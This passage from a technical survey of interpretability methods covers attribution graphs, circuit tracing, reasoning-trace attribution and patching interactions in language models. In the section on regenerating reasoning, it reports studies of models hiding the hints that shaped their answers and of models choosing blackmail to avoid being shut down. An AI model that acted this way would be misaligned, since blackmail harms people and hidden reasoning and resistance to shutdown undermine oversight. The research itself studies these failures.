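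This makes it possible to look for suppression. When Chen and colleagues explained the logit difference in favor of the repeated name, its first mention got 22.2% of the positive credit and its second only 7.3%. In control prompts with three different names, the name in the second mention's position got 23.9% for predicting itself and 8.7% for predicting an unrelated name. So the second mention got slightly less credit for predicting its own name than a name in that position normally gets for predicting an unrelated one. In three of the five Pythia models, the second mention's credit was negative.

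### High credit on every prompt

The table of connections leaves out layer 0 because its heads would otherwise crowd the top of the rankings. To find out why, Chen and colleagues compared IOI prompts with the three-name controls, in which no name repeats and the circuit has nothing to detect. These are some of the heads' shares of the credit flowing into the S-Inhibition Heads:

| Head | Role in the IOI circuit | IOI prompts | Controls |
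|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 3, head 0 | Duplicate Token | 4.39% | 0.21% |
| Layer 5, head 5 | Induction | 3.01% | 0.25% |
| Layer 1, head 8 | None | 6.15% | 7.71% |
| Layer 0, head 11 | None | 13.86% | 14.40% |
| Layer 0, head 1 | Duplicate Token | 10.82% | 14.65% |

The heads from layers 3 and 5 lost nearly all their credit without the repetition, while the layer-0 heads kept theirs. Chen and colleagues conclude that layer-0 components act like a bias term, contributing to every prompt whether or not the task is present. That contribution doesn't explain why the model responds to the repeated name.

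This is a difference between contribution and one kind of causal effect. A head that does the same thing on both prompts has no effect in path patching, however much it contributes, but removing it could still do great harm. In the Pythia tests, cutting early components off from later MLPs did the most damage.

Part of the high credit may also come from the key branch, which, like AttnLRP, gives credit for raising every attention score equally. If one component adds 10 to the score at every position and another adds 1 at a single position, only the second changes where the head attends, but the first gets ten elevenths of the key branch's credit at that position.

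A control prompt can expose such components, but it can also hide real members of a circuit. For example, head 1 in layer 0 is one of the Duplicate Token Heads that Wang and colleagues found, but its credit didn't fall in the controls. Some tasks have no suitable control. One is completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", for which Chen and colleagues had to remove layer 0 by hand. This moved the highest-ranked known components from between 4th and 10th place to between 2nd and 4th.

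### Attribution graphs with learned features

UNPACK traces credit through the model's own heads and neurons. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so a path through them can be hard to interpret. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic, therefore replaces the MLP blocks with learned features. A feature is a unit that is active on few tokens and often has a describable meaning, such as "the word 'digital'".

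They trained a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. If $x^\ell$ is the stream at layer $\ell$, the feature activations $a^\ell$ and the reconstructed MLP output $\hat{y}^\ell$ are

$$a^\ell = \text{JumpReLU}(W^\ell_{\text{enc}}\,x^\ell), \qquad \hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W^{\ell'\to\ell}_{\text{dec}}\,a^{\ell'}$$

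JumpReLU keeps values above a threshold and sets the rest to zero. Training minimizes the gap between $\hat{y}^\ell$ and the true MLP output and penalizes active features. The largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, about 88 of them active per token, and a normalized error of about 11.5%. The largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, about 235 of them active per token, and a normalized error of 21.7%.

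Swapping all the MLP blocks for these reconstructions gives a replacement model. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on only 50% of test prompts chosen to exclude easy predictions. The researchers therefore built a local replacement model for each prompt they studied. It holds the attention weights and normalization divisors fixed and adds back whatever the transcoder missed at each layer and position, so it reproduces the original output on that prompt exactly. This match isn't evidence that the features are right, because adding back the errors would produce it even with a badly trained transcoder.

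The attribution graph describes the local replacement model:

1. Make a node for each token embedding, active feature, error and likely next token.
2. Compute the edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ as $A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}$, where $a_s$ is the source's activation. The weight $w_{s\to t}$ adds up all the routes between them through the residual stream and the fixed attention heads. One backward pass from each target gives all its incoming edges.
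3. To measure indirect influence, take the edges' absolute values and scale those entering each node so that they sum to 1. Then add up the products along every path. If $A$ now holds the scaled edges, the sum is $A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I-A)^{-1} - I$.
4. Keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, and the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one five-hundredth of the edges.

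The edges into a feature add up exactly to its value before JumpReLU, but an edge's value can differ from the effect of removing it, even inside the local replacement model. Suppose edges of 1.5, 2 and −0.5 bring a feature to 3, and its threshold is 2. Removing the edge of 1.5 leaves 1.5, which is below the threshold, so the feature's activation falls from 3 to 0.

Not all the credit reaches the tokens, because tracing stops at errors, which have no incoming edges. In the graph that explains why the 18-layer model completes "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone", 61% of the influence came from tokens and 39% from errors. With a separate transcoder for each layer, only 37% came from tokens. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open-source library for training cross-layer transcoders, reports about 80% for GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. For a malware request disguised with scrambled capitals and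 letters, nearly all the nodes at the prompt's tokens were errors, so Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace the refusal to its source.

When the features work well, the graphs can be informative. The 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph, three main paths start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", pass through features that promote each word's first letter, and end at a feature that promotes "DAG". A list of token scores could rank the three words but would not show that each one supplied its first letter.

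### Changing features in the original model

To test such paths, Ameisen and colleagues changed features in the original model. They chose a range of layers, set the MLP outputs there to what they would be with the feature changed, and let the later layers recompute. They did this in Claude 3.5 Haiku for the sum 36 + 59, whose graph had one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size. Reversing the features for a number ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98 but left the features for the approximate size mostly intact. The last digit would be 8 if the model had added 9 and 9 instead of 6 and 9. By the same reasoning, reversing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but it gave 91.

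The researchers also switched off every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts. The rank correlation between one feature's influence on another in the graph and its measured effect in the original model was 0.72. This is good evidence that the graphs find real connections, but the experiments kept the attention weights fixed, as the graphs do. With those weights fixed, a direct edge is also almost guaranteed to pass the test, because the intervention adds the same vector that was used to compute the edge in the graph. The test is therefore informative mainly about whether effects continue beyond the next feature.

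The local replacement model matches the original less well over longer distances. Ameisen and colleagues made the same small changes in both models. One layer later, the cosine similarity between the two responses was about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. Over further layers, the responses diverged, especially in size. A long path in a graph therefore needs its own test in the original model, even if every edge in it is exact in the replacement.

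### What fixed attention hides

In the acronym graph, "National" has hardly any influence. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word mainly affects where the heads attend, which the graph holds fixed. If so, its low score is a poor predictor of the effect of replacing the word.

These graphs sometimes leave out the part that explains the output. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph shows an edge from the earlier "Sally" to the answer, but it doesn't show that the first "Aunt" led the model to that earlier "Sally".

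Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, addressed this in July 2025. An attention score multiplies a query by a key, so if features describe the vectors at both positions, the score splits into one term for each pair of features:

$$\frac{(x_q W_Q)\cdot(x_k W_K)}{\sqrt{d_k}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}}\sum_{i,j} a_i b_j\,(u_i W_Q)\cdot(v_j W_K) + \text{bias and error terms}$$

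Here $a_i$ and $u_i$ are the activation and vector of a feature at the querying position, and $b_j$ and $v_j$ are those of a feature at the position the head might attend to. The method also calculates how much each head contributes to each edge in the graph. The number of possible routes through heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features, so to keep the calculation manageable, the method uses features of the residual stream at every layer instead of transcoders. As a result, edges through MLP blocks are no longer linear.

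For the Aunt Sally prompt, the largest terms came from pairs involving a feature at "Sally" for names of aunts and uncles. This feature relied on information that other heads had copied from "Aunt", one position earlier. When Kamath and colleagues removed the feature from the keys of the relevant heads, the model stopped predicting "Sally" and predicted other typical names for aunts instead. This experiment let the attention weights change, so it tested a route from the first "Aunt" that the earlier graphs couldn't contain.

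A similar analysis explained how the model answers "The color of a banana is yellow?" with "Yes" and the same question about red with "No". Both graphs had strong edges from "banana", which didn't clearly explain the different answers. One group of attention heads attends from the color word to "banana" when the two match, and another group does so when they clash. Adding a "red" feature to these heads' queries and subtracting a "yellow" one changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The color affects the answer by selecting which heads attend to "banana", so a token score computed with fixed attention could easily credit the wrong word.

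The method explains each attention score separately, but softmax makes each position's attention weight depend on the scores at every position. A head may attend to "Sally" because that token's score is high or because all the other scores are low, and Kamath and colleagues still have to look for causes of the low scores by hand.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes an application to 129 two-choice questions that Claude 3.5 Haiku answered perfectly. Adding a statement of harmful intent lowered its accuracy to 48.1%. The researchers found that a refusal feature in the queries combined with harm features in the keys to turn attention away from the correct answer. Suppressing that one feature raised accuracy to 93%, which is strong evidence that the statement acted through attention.

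### Later uses and other units

In *circuit-tracer*, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) released an open-source version of the attribution graphs and tested it on Gemma-2 2B. For a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed a path through features for Texas. The researchers multiplied those features by −4 and set features for California to ten times their values on a prompt about Oakland. The probability of "Austin" fell from 0.441 to 0.087, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 0.303. The features can steer the answer, but such extreme values don't show how much the features matter at their ordinary strength.

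*Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used the graphs to study how a model answers questions using retrieved documents. It compared 500 right and 500 wrong answers from Llama 3 8B on each of three question sets. The right answers had longer paths and drew on more tokens than the wrong ones, where influence was concentrated on a few. But the graphs fix the attention weights, so they can't explain why the model attended to one passage rather than another, even though wrong answers often result from which passage it attended to.

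Replacing MLP blocks has had mixed results outside language models. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaced all 32 blocks in an image generator without adding the errors back. The images kept their composition and style but differed in fine detail. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that an image classifier performed almost normally when transcoders replaced its late layers, but worse when they replaced every layer at all positions.

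Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers graphs of Qwen3-1.7B from a team at Fudan University. The team replaced the attention blocks, as well as the MLPs, with interpretable units.

Other researchers have gone back to the model's own neurons, which need no replacement model and leave no reconstruction errors. Ameisen and colleagues had found that neurons did worse than learned features on all their measures. But in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) controlled a model's choice of singular or plural verbs with a circuit of about 100 neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them, and found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. This weakens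 one of the main reasons for learning separate features, although a graph of neurons with fixed attention would still miss the first "Aunt".

Anthropic now puts less emphasis on complete maps of this kind. Lindsey (2026) wrote in December, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that the team had shifted from decomposing whole models into components toward work with nearer-term safety uses, such as finding the causes of unwanted behavior.

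## Tracing through text the model has written

A model that reasons before answering writes much of its own input. Suppose the prompt is "A box holds 3 pens. How many pens are in 4 boxes?" and the model writes "3 pens × 4 = 12 pens" before it answers "12". It can copy the answer from its reasoning. An attribution for the answer will probably give most of the credit to the 12 in the reasoning and little to the 3 in the prompt, even though the model only wrote that 12 because of the 3.

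That attribution is right about the last step, but it covers only one of the many passes that produced the response. When researchers run the model once over the finished text, the reasoning tokens are inputs, just like the prompt tokens. The prompt can still affect the vectors at the reasoning tokens' positions through attention. But nothing in that pass connects the prompt to the choice of those tokens, because the model chose them in earlier passes.

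*Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with Qwen3-8B on a task that follows a value through a chain of variable assignments. As the reasoning got longer, its share of the credit rose from about 80% to over 90%. The fraction of key prompt tokens ranked in the top tenth of prompt tokens by credit fell from 26% to below 10%. This pilot used a single example, so we can't tell from it how common the problem is.

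### Passing credit on through the reasoning

FlashTrace, the method Pan and colleagues propose, attributes the answer first and then attributes the reasoning that received credit for it:

1. Run the model once over the prompt, reasoning and answer, and store the activations and attention weights.
2. Take the answer as the target span $S$. At each layer, add up the vectors at its positions to get a single target vector. Also add up what each source position $j$ contributed to the span. For an attention head, this is $v_j \sum_{i \in S} a_{ij}$, where $v_j$ is the value at $j$ after the output matrix.
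3. Score each contribution by its closeness to the target vector, using the same measure as ALTI and Information Flow Routes. Normalize the scores and combine them across layers to get each token's share of the credit, $w^{(0)}$. Let $\rho_0$ be the total share that went to the reasoning.
4. Make the reasoning the new target span, weight each of its tokens by its share in $w^{(0)}$, and repeat steps 2 and 3 to get $w^{(1)}$.
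5. Add up the prompt tokens' shares, scaling each later round by the credit that reached it:

$$w_{\text{final}} = w^{(0)}_{\text{prompt}} + \rho_0\, w^{(1)}_{\text{prompt}} + \rho_0\rho_1\, w^{(2)}_{\text{prompt}} + \cdots$$

For example, suppose the first round gives 5% of the credit to the "3" in the pens prompt, 15% to the rest of the prompt and 80% to the reasoning. The second round divides the reasoning's share, giving 50% of it to the "3", 10% to the rest of the prompt and 40% to earlier reasoning. The "3" ends up with $0.05 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.45$ and the rest of the prompt with $0.15 + 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.23$. The other 0.32 is still in the reasoning. Further rounds could move more of it to the prompt, but Pan and colleagues use only one extra round in their main experiments.

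Step 2 makes the method fast. The vector $v_j$ is the same for every target token, so FlashTrace computes it only once, however long the span is. For a span of 5,000 tokens, FlashTrace took under 20 seconds, while running Information Flow Routes token by token took over 38 minutes. The drawback is that vectors pointing in opposite directions can cancel when the method adds them up, although Pan and colleagues saw no sign that this hurt their results.

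The second round also measures something slightly different from what we set out to measure. Its formula explains the vectors at the reasoning positions, but the model chose each reasoning token using the vector one position earlier. Pan and colleagues describe the scores as measures of contribution rather than direct causal effects, and rely on deletion tests to connect contribution to causal effect.

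### Does the extra round help?

These are some of the results on Qwen3-8B. Recovery is the fraction of the known evidence that ranked in the top tenth of the prompt, and RISE is the deletion score, where lower is better. IFR stands for Information Flow Routes.

| Task | Recovery: IFR | Recovery: AttnLRP | Recovery: FlashTrace | RISE: IFR | RISE: AttnLRP | RISE: FlashTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
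| Variables, 4 steps | 25% | 23% | 76% | 0.102 | 0.324 | 0.110 |
| Variables, 6 steps | 20% | 20% | 66% | 0.125 | 0.338 | 0.122 |
| Variables, 10 steps | 16% | 17% | 51% | 0.153 | 0.357 | 0.143 |

| MoreHopQA | – | – | – | 0.146 | 0.286 | 0.128 |

FlashTrace found about three times as much of the variable chain as Information Flow Routes did, yet their deletion scores were nearly equal. Perhaps deleting one or two links is enough to make the response unlikely, so finding the other links adds little to the score.

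The paper's own ablation doesn't support its claim that recursion significantly improves faithfulness. On MoreHopQA, a set of multi-step questions, RISE was 0.127 with no extra round, 0.128 with one and 0.133 with three. MAS, which also takes the sizes of the scores into account, only moved from 0.209 to 0.205 with one extra round. The deletion test ranks only prompt tokens, so the amount of credit the reasoning receives matters only if it changes the order of those tokens. FlashTrace's lead on this task therefore seems to come from scoring the answer as a span.

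Pan and colleagues also report two kinds of failure. When many tokens each supply a little of the evidence, FlashTrace spreads the credit thinly and can miss important tokens. It can also give formatting and connecting words more credit than they deserve. They advise treating the scores in such cases as a rough guide to where the evidence is.

Other methods apply the same idea to different units. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) passes influence through a graph of the generated text, and *Tokengeist* (2026) traces it through the turns of an agent's conversation. *Tokengeist* runs the same code with and without recursion, which is a clean test of whether recursion helps.

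### Adding up every path, in images and text

A fixed number of rounds can miss evidence that reaches the answer by many weak paths. *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a vision-language model, which splits an image into patches and processes them as tokens. An officer's cap affected the response through words such as "wearing" and "badge". Among 176 patches, the cap ranked 164th by direct attribution, 51st by its strongest path and 2nd by the sum of all its paths.

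Their method, VTRACE, first builds a matrix $W$ of direct contributions from each token to each later one. An entry measures how well what the source supplied through attention lines up with the receiver's total attention update. Before measuring this, VTRACE subtracts the average for the source's own kind, image or text, so that only what is specific to that token counts. After dividing $W$ by its largest entry to get $\hat{W}$, it adds up all the paths as attribution graphs do, but with a number $\gamma$ that sets how much longer paths count:

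$$R = \gamma\hat{W} + \gamma^2\hat{W}^2 + \cdots = (I - \gamma\hat{W})^{-1} - I$$

The sum is exact because tokens can influence only later tokens, so no path can be longer than the text. A token's score combines the paths that start at it with those that pass through it, so a prompt token can get credit for relaying information from earlier tokens.

VTRACE then rescales the image scores so that images and text can be ranked together. It masks the image alone, the text alone, and both together, and measures how far the log-probability of the response falls each time. If the drops are 3, 5 and 10 respectively, the image's share is the average of its effect when masked first (3) and when masked second ($10 - 5 = 5$), which is 4 out of 10.

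On six visual reasoning benchmarks with Qwen3-VL-8B, VTRACE lowered the joint deletion score by 18.0% compared with the strongest competitor. It also raised the insertion score by 7.1%. The insertion score measures how quickly the response recovers as the top-ranked tokens are restored.

Here the indirect paths made a large difference. Without them, joint insertion fell from 0.610 to 0.470 and joint deletion rose from 0.187 to 0.273. However, Information Flow Routes scored above 0.470 on all six benchmarks, even though it doesn't trace paths through the reasoning. So part of the gain from indirect paths may come from making up for weak direct scores.

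### Removing a reasoning step

Researchers can also delete a step and measure the effect on what follows, rather than dividing credit. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter et al., 2026) does this with a method called AttriCoT. The method splits the prompt and response into units, such as sentences, and removes one unit at a time. After each removal, it runs the model over the remaining text and records the average log-probability per token of every later unit. A linear model then estimates how much each unit's presence raised the average log-probability of each later unit. When the method removes only single units and uses no regularization, this estimate equals the measured drop.

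AttriCoT needs one full pass per unit. To save computation, Wei and colleagues also tried intervening on attention in a single layer. Suppose the removed unit is $u$, and a head at the target position gives position $j$ the weight $p_j$ and reads the value $v_j$ from it. As in attention knockout, they set the weights on $u$ to zero and rescale the rest:

$$a' = \frac{\sum_{j \notin u} p_j v_j}{1 - \sum_{j \in u} p_j}$$

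If the removed unit has a weight of 0.5 and the other two have weights of 0.3 and 0.2, the remaining weights become 0.6 and 0.4. The method rescales the weights this way for every head in the chosen layer, sends the result through that layer's MLP block, and computes the logits directly from the output, skipping all later layers. It needs one full pass to get the stored values and a very short pass for each removal.

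This shortcut leaves out what Wei and colleagues call second-order effects. Removing a unit from the text would also change the keys and values of every later unit, but the method leaves them unchanged. As with attention knockout, later positions may therefore still hold a copy of the unit's content, such as the 12. These effects are the indirect influence that FlashTrace and VTRACE are meant to recover.

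The evaluation removed the top-ranked units, up to 20% of those before the target, and measured the area under the curve of the drop in log-probability. Higher is better. The closest existing method is the sentence masking in *Thought Anchors* (2025), which measures how much the distributions over next tokens change. These are the results on GSM8K:

| Method | DS-Llama-8B | DS-Qwen-14B | DS-Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
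|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttriCoT | 231.0 | 216.7 | 138.6 | 166.6 |
| *Thought Anchors* masking | 195.6 | 181.8 | 123.4 | 161.3 |
| Attention intervention | 107.1 | 87.4 | 65.7 | 58.3 |
| Attention intervention, trained | 101.4 | 111.4 | 61.9 | 56.0 |

The attention method did less than half as well as AttriCoT on every model. Training the short path to the logits on ten problems helped only DS-Qwen-14B. We can't tell how much of the gap comes from the frozen keys and values and how much from changing one layer and skipping the rest. The test also favors AttriCoT because both use the same kind of removal to compute scores. Still, AttriCoT beat the masking method on 19 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, usually by a clear margin.

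### The same response or a new one

All of these evaluations hold the written response fixed. They change the input and measure how likely the model finds the old text, as DeltaTrace does. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) defines such a score for prompt token $\mu$ as

$$A_\mu = \log\frac{P(r \mid p)}{P(r \mid p \text{ without } p_\mu)}$$

where $p$ is the prompt and $r$ is the response. The alternative is to change the prompt, let the model write a new response and see whether the answer changes.

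The pens prompt shows how far apart the results can be. Suppose the model writes "3 pens × 4 = 12 pens" with probability 0.8 and otherwise words the same calculation differently. Changing "3" to "5" or "pens" to "cups" lowers the probability of that exact sentence to 0.01. With "5" in the prompt, the model otherwise calculates 20. With "cups", it otherwise writes "3 cups × 4 = 12 cups". The other probabilities below are invented too:

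| Prompt | Answer 12, old reasoning kept | Whole old response | Answer 12, new reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| "3" becomes "5" | 0.96 | 0.0096 | 0.01 |
| "pens" becomes "cups" | 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.99 |

Changing the 3 almost always changes the answer if the model writes new reasoning, but hardly affects it if the old reasoning is kept, because the model copies the 12 from it. Scoring the whole old response does show that the 3 matters, but it makes "pens" look just as important, even though changing that word never changes the answer.

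If we keep the old reasoning fixed, we can measure how much the answer still depends on the prompt given that reasoning. Scoring the whole response shows which prompt words made that exact text likely. We have to let the model write again to find out whether a different prompt would have led to a different answer. FlashTrace's weighting may help with "pens", which gets little credit in the second round if the answer draws mostly on the 12. But FlashTrace's deletion test scores the whole old response, so it can't show whether the weighting works.

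### Letting the model write again

Regenerating a response can also show whether a prompt affects the answer through the text the model has written. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) gave a reasoning model multiple-choice questions with hints toward a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". They found 40 questions on which the hint raised the rate of that answer by more than 10 percentage points. For each, they picked a response that gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

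They then removed the hint from the prompt, kept the first few sentences of the reasoning and had the model finish it 100 times. The more of the old reasoning they kept, the more often the model chose the hinted answer, usually without a jump at any one sentence. Because the hint was no longer in the prompt, this is strong evidence that it influenced the answer indirectly, through text that never mentions it. The influence was spread over many small choices, such as writing "Wait" 30% less often when the model had a hint. This is a problem for any method that looks for a few responsible tokens.

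Regenerating text can also test single reasoning steps, but the model may write a deleted idea again later. Macar and colleagues therefore kept resampling until the idea no longer appeared. They tested this in a scenario where models could blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. Sentences about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four attempts, and removing them barely changed how often the models chose blackmail. Removing sentences that set out a plan had a larger effect.

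Sampling is random, so a new response may differ by chance even if the prompt hasn't changed. Macar and colleagues deal with this by drawing many samples, which takes a lot of computation. For a single response, *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) instead reuses the original random numbers after the prompt changes. The sampler adds one of these numbers to each token's log-probability and picks the token with the highest total. If it picked A when A had a probability of 0.6 and B had 0.4, it will pick A again when the probabilities become 0.7 and 0.3, whereas a fresh draw would give B 30% of the time.

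*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) applies the same idea to existing text by inferring random numbers that could have produced it. Reusing these numbers with a different prompt shows what that particular response would have been, whereas fresh samples show how the prompt changes responses in general. However, the random numbers are tied to positions in the text, so an extra word early in the response pairs everything after it with different random numbers.

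## Interactions and backup components

The effect of removing a token, a sentence or an attention head depends on what the rest of the model is doing. Vaidyanathan and colleagues defined the interaction effect to quantify this dependence, and measured it in real language models.

### Noising effect = denoising effect + interaction

Suppose someone patches a component $M$. Other routes carry information around it, such as the skip connection and the other heads in its layer. Both $M$ and the rest of the network can be in a clean or a corrupted state, which gives four possible runs:

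| | $M$ clean | $M$ corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Rest clean | $Y_{11}$ | $Y_{10}$ |
| Rest corrupted | $Y_{01}$ | $Y_{00}$ |

$Y_{11}$ is the output of the ordinary clean run and $Y_{00}$ that of the corrupted run. The other two runs are patched. The noising effect compares the top row and the denoising effect compares the bottom row:

$$\text{noising} = Y_{11} - Y_{10}, \qquad \text{denoising} = Y_{01} - Y_{00}$$

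Subtracting one from the other gives the interaction:

$$\text{noising} - \text{denoising} = Y_{11} - Y_{10} - Y_{01} + Y_{00} = \text{interaction}$$

The noising effect equals the denoising effect plus the interaction. This is arithmetic, so it holds for any network and any pair of prompts. For $x_1$ in the small network with two sufficient inputs, the four outputs are $Y_{11} = 1$, $Y_{10} = 1$, $Y_{01} = 1$ and $Y_{00} = 0$, so the interaction is $1 - 1 - 1 + 0 = -1$. The denoising effect is 1, so the noising effect is $1 - 1 = 0$. For the AND gate $f = x_1x_2$, the denoising effect is 0 and the interaction is +1, so the noising effect is 1.

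The paper takes its terms from causal mediation analysis, which studies how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable. It calls the noising effect the natural indirect effect (NIE), the denoising effect the pure indirect effect (PIE), and the interaction INT. Judea Pearl's original definition of the NIE matches what this paper calls the PIE, so readers can't tell from the term NIE alone which experiment someone ran.

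Calling a denoising effect "pure" can also mislead. The term means that every route around the component stays at its corrupted value, but the component might behave differently in a third state that is neither the clean nor the corrupted one. Both effects therefore depend on the state of the rest of the network as well as on the component.

### When the interaction vanishes

Let $\delta_M$ be the change in the component's output between the two prompts, and $\delta_B$ the change in everything that bypasses it. Both add to the residual stream, and the later layers turn the stream into the output measure. If that later computation is smooth, then

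$$\text{interaction} = \delta_M^{\top}\,\bar{H}\,\delta_B, \qquad |\text{interaction}| \le \lVert\delta_M\rVert\,\lVert\delta_B\rVert\,\max\lVert H\rVert$$

The matrix $H$ holds the second derivatives of the output measure with respect to the stream, and $\bar{H}$ is its average over the region between the four runs. For example, suppose the output is $z^2$ and $z$ starts at 0. The component adds 3 to $z$ and the rest adds 2. The noising effect is then $25 - 4 = 21$ and the denoising effect is $9 - 0 = 9$. The difference of 12 is $3 \times 2 \times 2$, the product of the two changes and the second derivative of $z^2$, which is 2.

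The interaction can therefore be large only if the component changes a lot, the rest changes a lot and the later layers are strongly curved. It is zero if the new prompt leaves either the component or the rest unchanged, or if their effects on the output add up. In the small network, the hidden neurons' effects add up, so their interactions are zero. The inputs go through a ReLU together, and their interaction is −1 because the first unit of $x_1 + x_2$ raises the output by 1 and the second raises it by 0. The formula with second derivatives doesn't cover a ReLU's kink, but the kink has the same effect as curvature, with the slope changing all at once instead of gradually.

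The choice of corrupted prompt controls the first two factors. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all the attention heads in GPT-2 small by noising effect and by denoising effect, then compared the rankings:

| Task | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | 0.996 |
| IOI, with the two names swapped | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | 0.603 |
| Completing a range of years | 0.513 |
| IOI, with three unrelated names | 0.509 |

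The IOI rows use the same model and behavior and differ only in the corrupted prompt. In larger models the agreement was sometimes much lower, falling to 0.15 for IOI with unrelated names in GPT-2 medium and to 0.10 for the year task in GPT-2 XL. When agreement is this low, the ranking depends mostly on the direction of patching.

A method for finding circuits can do well on artificial test models and still fail on a trained model, because the test models may have almost no interactions. Researchers test these methods on the output of Tracr, a tool that compiles short programs into transformer weights, because they already know the correct circuit. In 99 of 129 such programs, the interaction was practically zero for every component and input pair.

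### How each ranking fails on the IOI task

The paper's main study uses 1,000 pairs of IOI prompts in GPT-2 small, where the corrupted prompt contains three unrelated names. The output measure is the logit difference between the right and wrong names. These are some of the heads, with their ranks among all 144:

| Head | Role | Denoising | Interaction | Noising | Denoising rank | Noising rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
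| L9H9 | Name Mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| L9H6 | Name Mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| L10H10 | Backup Name Mover | 0.481 | −0.368 | 0.113 | 4 | 20 |
| L8H6 | S-Inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 | 133 | 1 |
| L5H5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 | 19 | 2 |
| L3H0 | Duplicate Token | 0.000 | 0.544 | 0.544 | 63 | 5 |
| L10H7 | Negative Name Mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 | 144 | 144 |

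L9H9 (head 9 in layer 9) copies the right name to the output. Putting its clean output into a corrupted run raises the logit difference more than doing so for any other head. Removing it from a clean run (noising) lowers the logit difference by only 0.294, because the rest of the model makes up for most of the loss. L9H6 also copies the name, but removing it slightly raises the logit difference, so a ranking based only on noising would place it near the bottom.

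Noising also underrates the backup heads, which can copy the name when the main heads fail. Four of them behave like Name Mover Heads. These four rank between 4th and 12th under denoising, but between 15th and 128th under noising.

Denoising misses heads whose effect depends on context. The Duplicate Token, Induction and Previous Token Heads help the model detect that "John" has occurred twice. Noising ranks all nine in the top 26, while denoising ranks only L5H5 that high. Restoring one of these heads in the corrupted run does little because later heads can use its output only if the right names are in the prompt. The corrupted prompt has three other names, so the Name Mover Heads have no "Mary" to copy.

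The two Negative Name Mover Heads push against the right answer, and both rankings place them last. Keeping only the 26 highest-ranked heads therefore leaves them out, even though their effects are among the largest. Noising also understates the harm L10H7 does, giving −1.249 instead of −1.614. The harm also depends on other heads. The noising effects of both harmful heads are only about half as large without L8H6, and L10H7 even helps when the Name Mover Heads are absent, with an effect of +0.27.

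These numbers are all averages over 1,000 pairs. For 22 of the 26 heads in the circuit, the denoising effect varies from prompt to prompt by more than its average size, so a head's average rank is weak evidence about why the model gave a particular answer.

### Removing several components at once

Individual effects don't predict what happens when someone removes a group. For two sets of components $A$ and $B$,

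$$\text{effect}(A \text{ and } B) = \text{effect}(A) + \text{effect}(B) + \text{cross-interaction}(A, B)$$

In the small network, corrupting either input alone has an effect of 0 and corrupting both has an effect of 1, so the cross-interaction is +1. A positive value means that each part matters more once the other is gone, as happens when parts are redundant. With more than two parts, every group of two or more has its own term, so a circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million terms.

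These terms can be large. Replacing the outputs of the 26 heads in the IOI circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but replacing those of all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads explain the gap, because their effect depends on whether the circuit is working. Replacing their outputs lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit's outputs have already been replaced, because by then these heads are pushing the model toward the wrong name. The cross-interaction is −2.52, and the same ordering held on 860 of the 1,000 pairs.

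Cross-interactions can also reveal how components are connected. All 36 pairings of an S-Inhibition Head with a head that detects the repetition have negative values, because the two heads work in a chain and disrupting one means the other contributes less. In the year task, the second and third MLP blocks overlap instead. Replacing one alone reduces performance by 0.374 and the other alone by 0.517, but replacing both reduces it by 1.107, which is more than the sum of 0.891.

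A single head's interaction isn't enough to identify a backup. L10H10 and two other backup heads have negative interactions, but their effects hardly change when the Name Mover Heads are removed. L10H2 has an interaction of only −0.07, yet the group test, and only that test, shows its noising effect growing from 0.05 to 0.31 without those heads.

### A short history of self-repair

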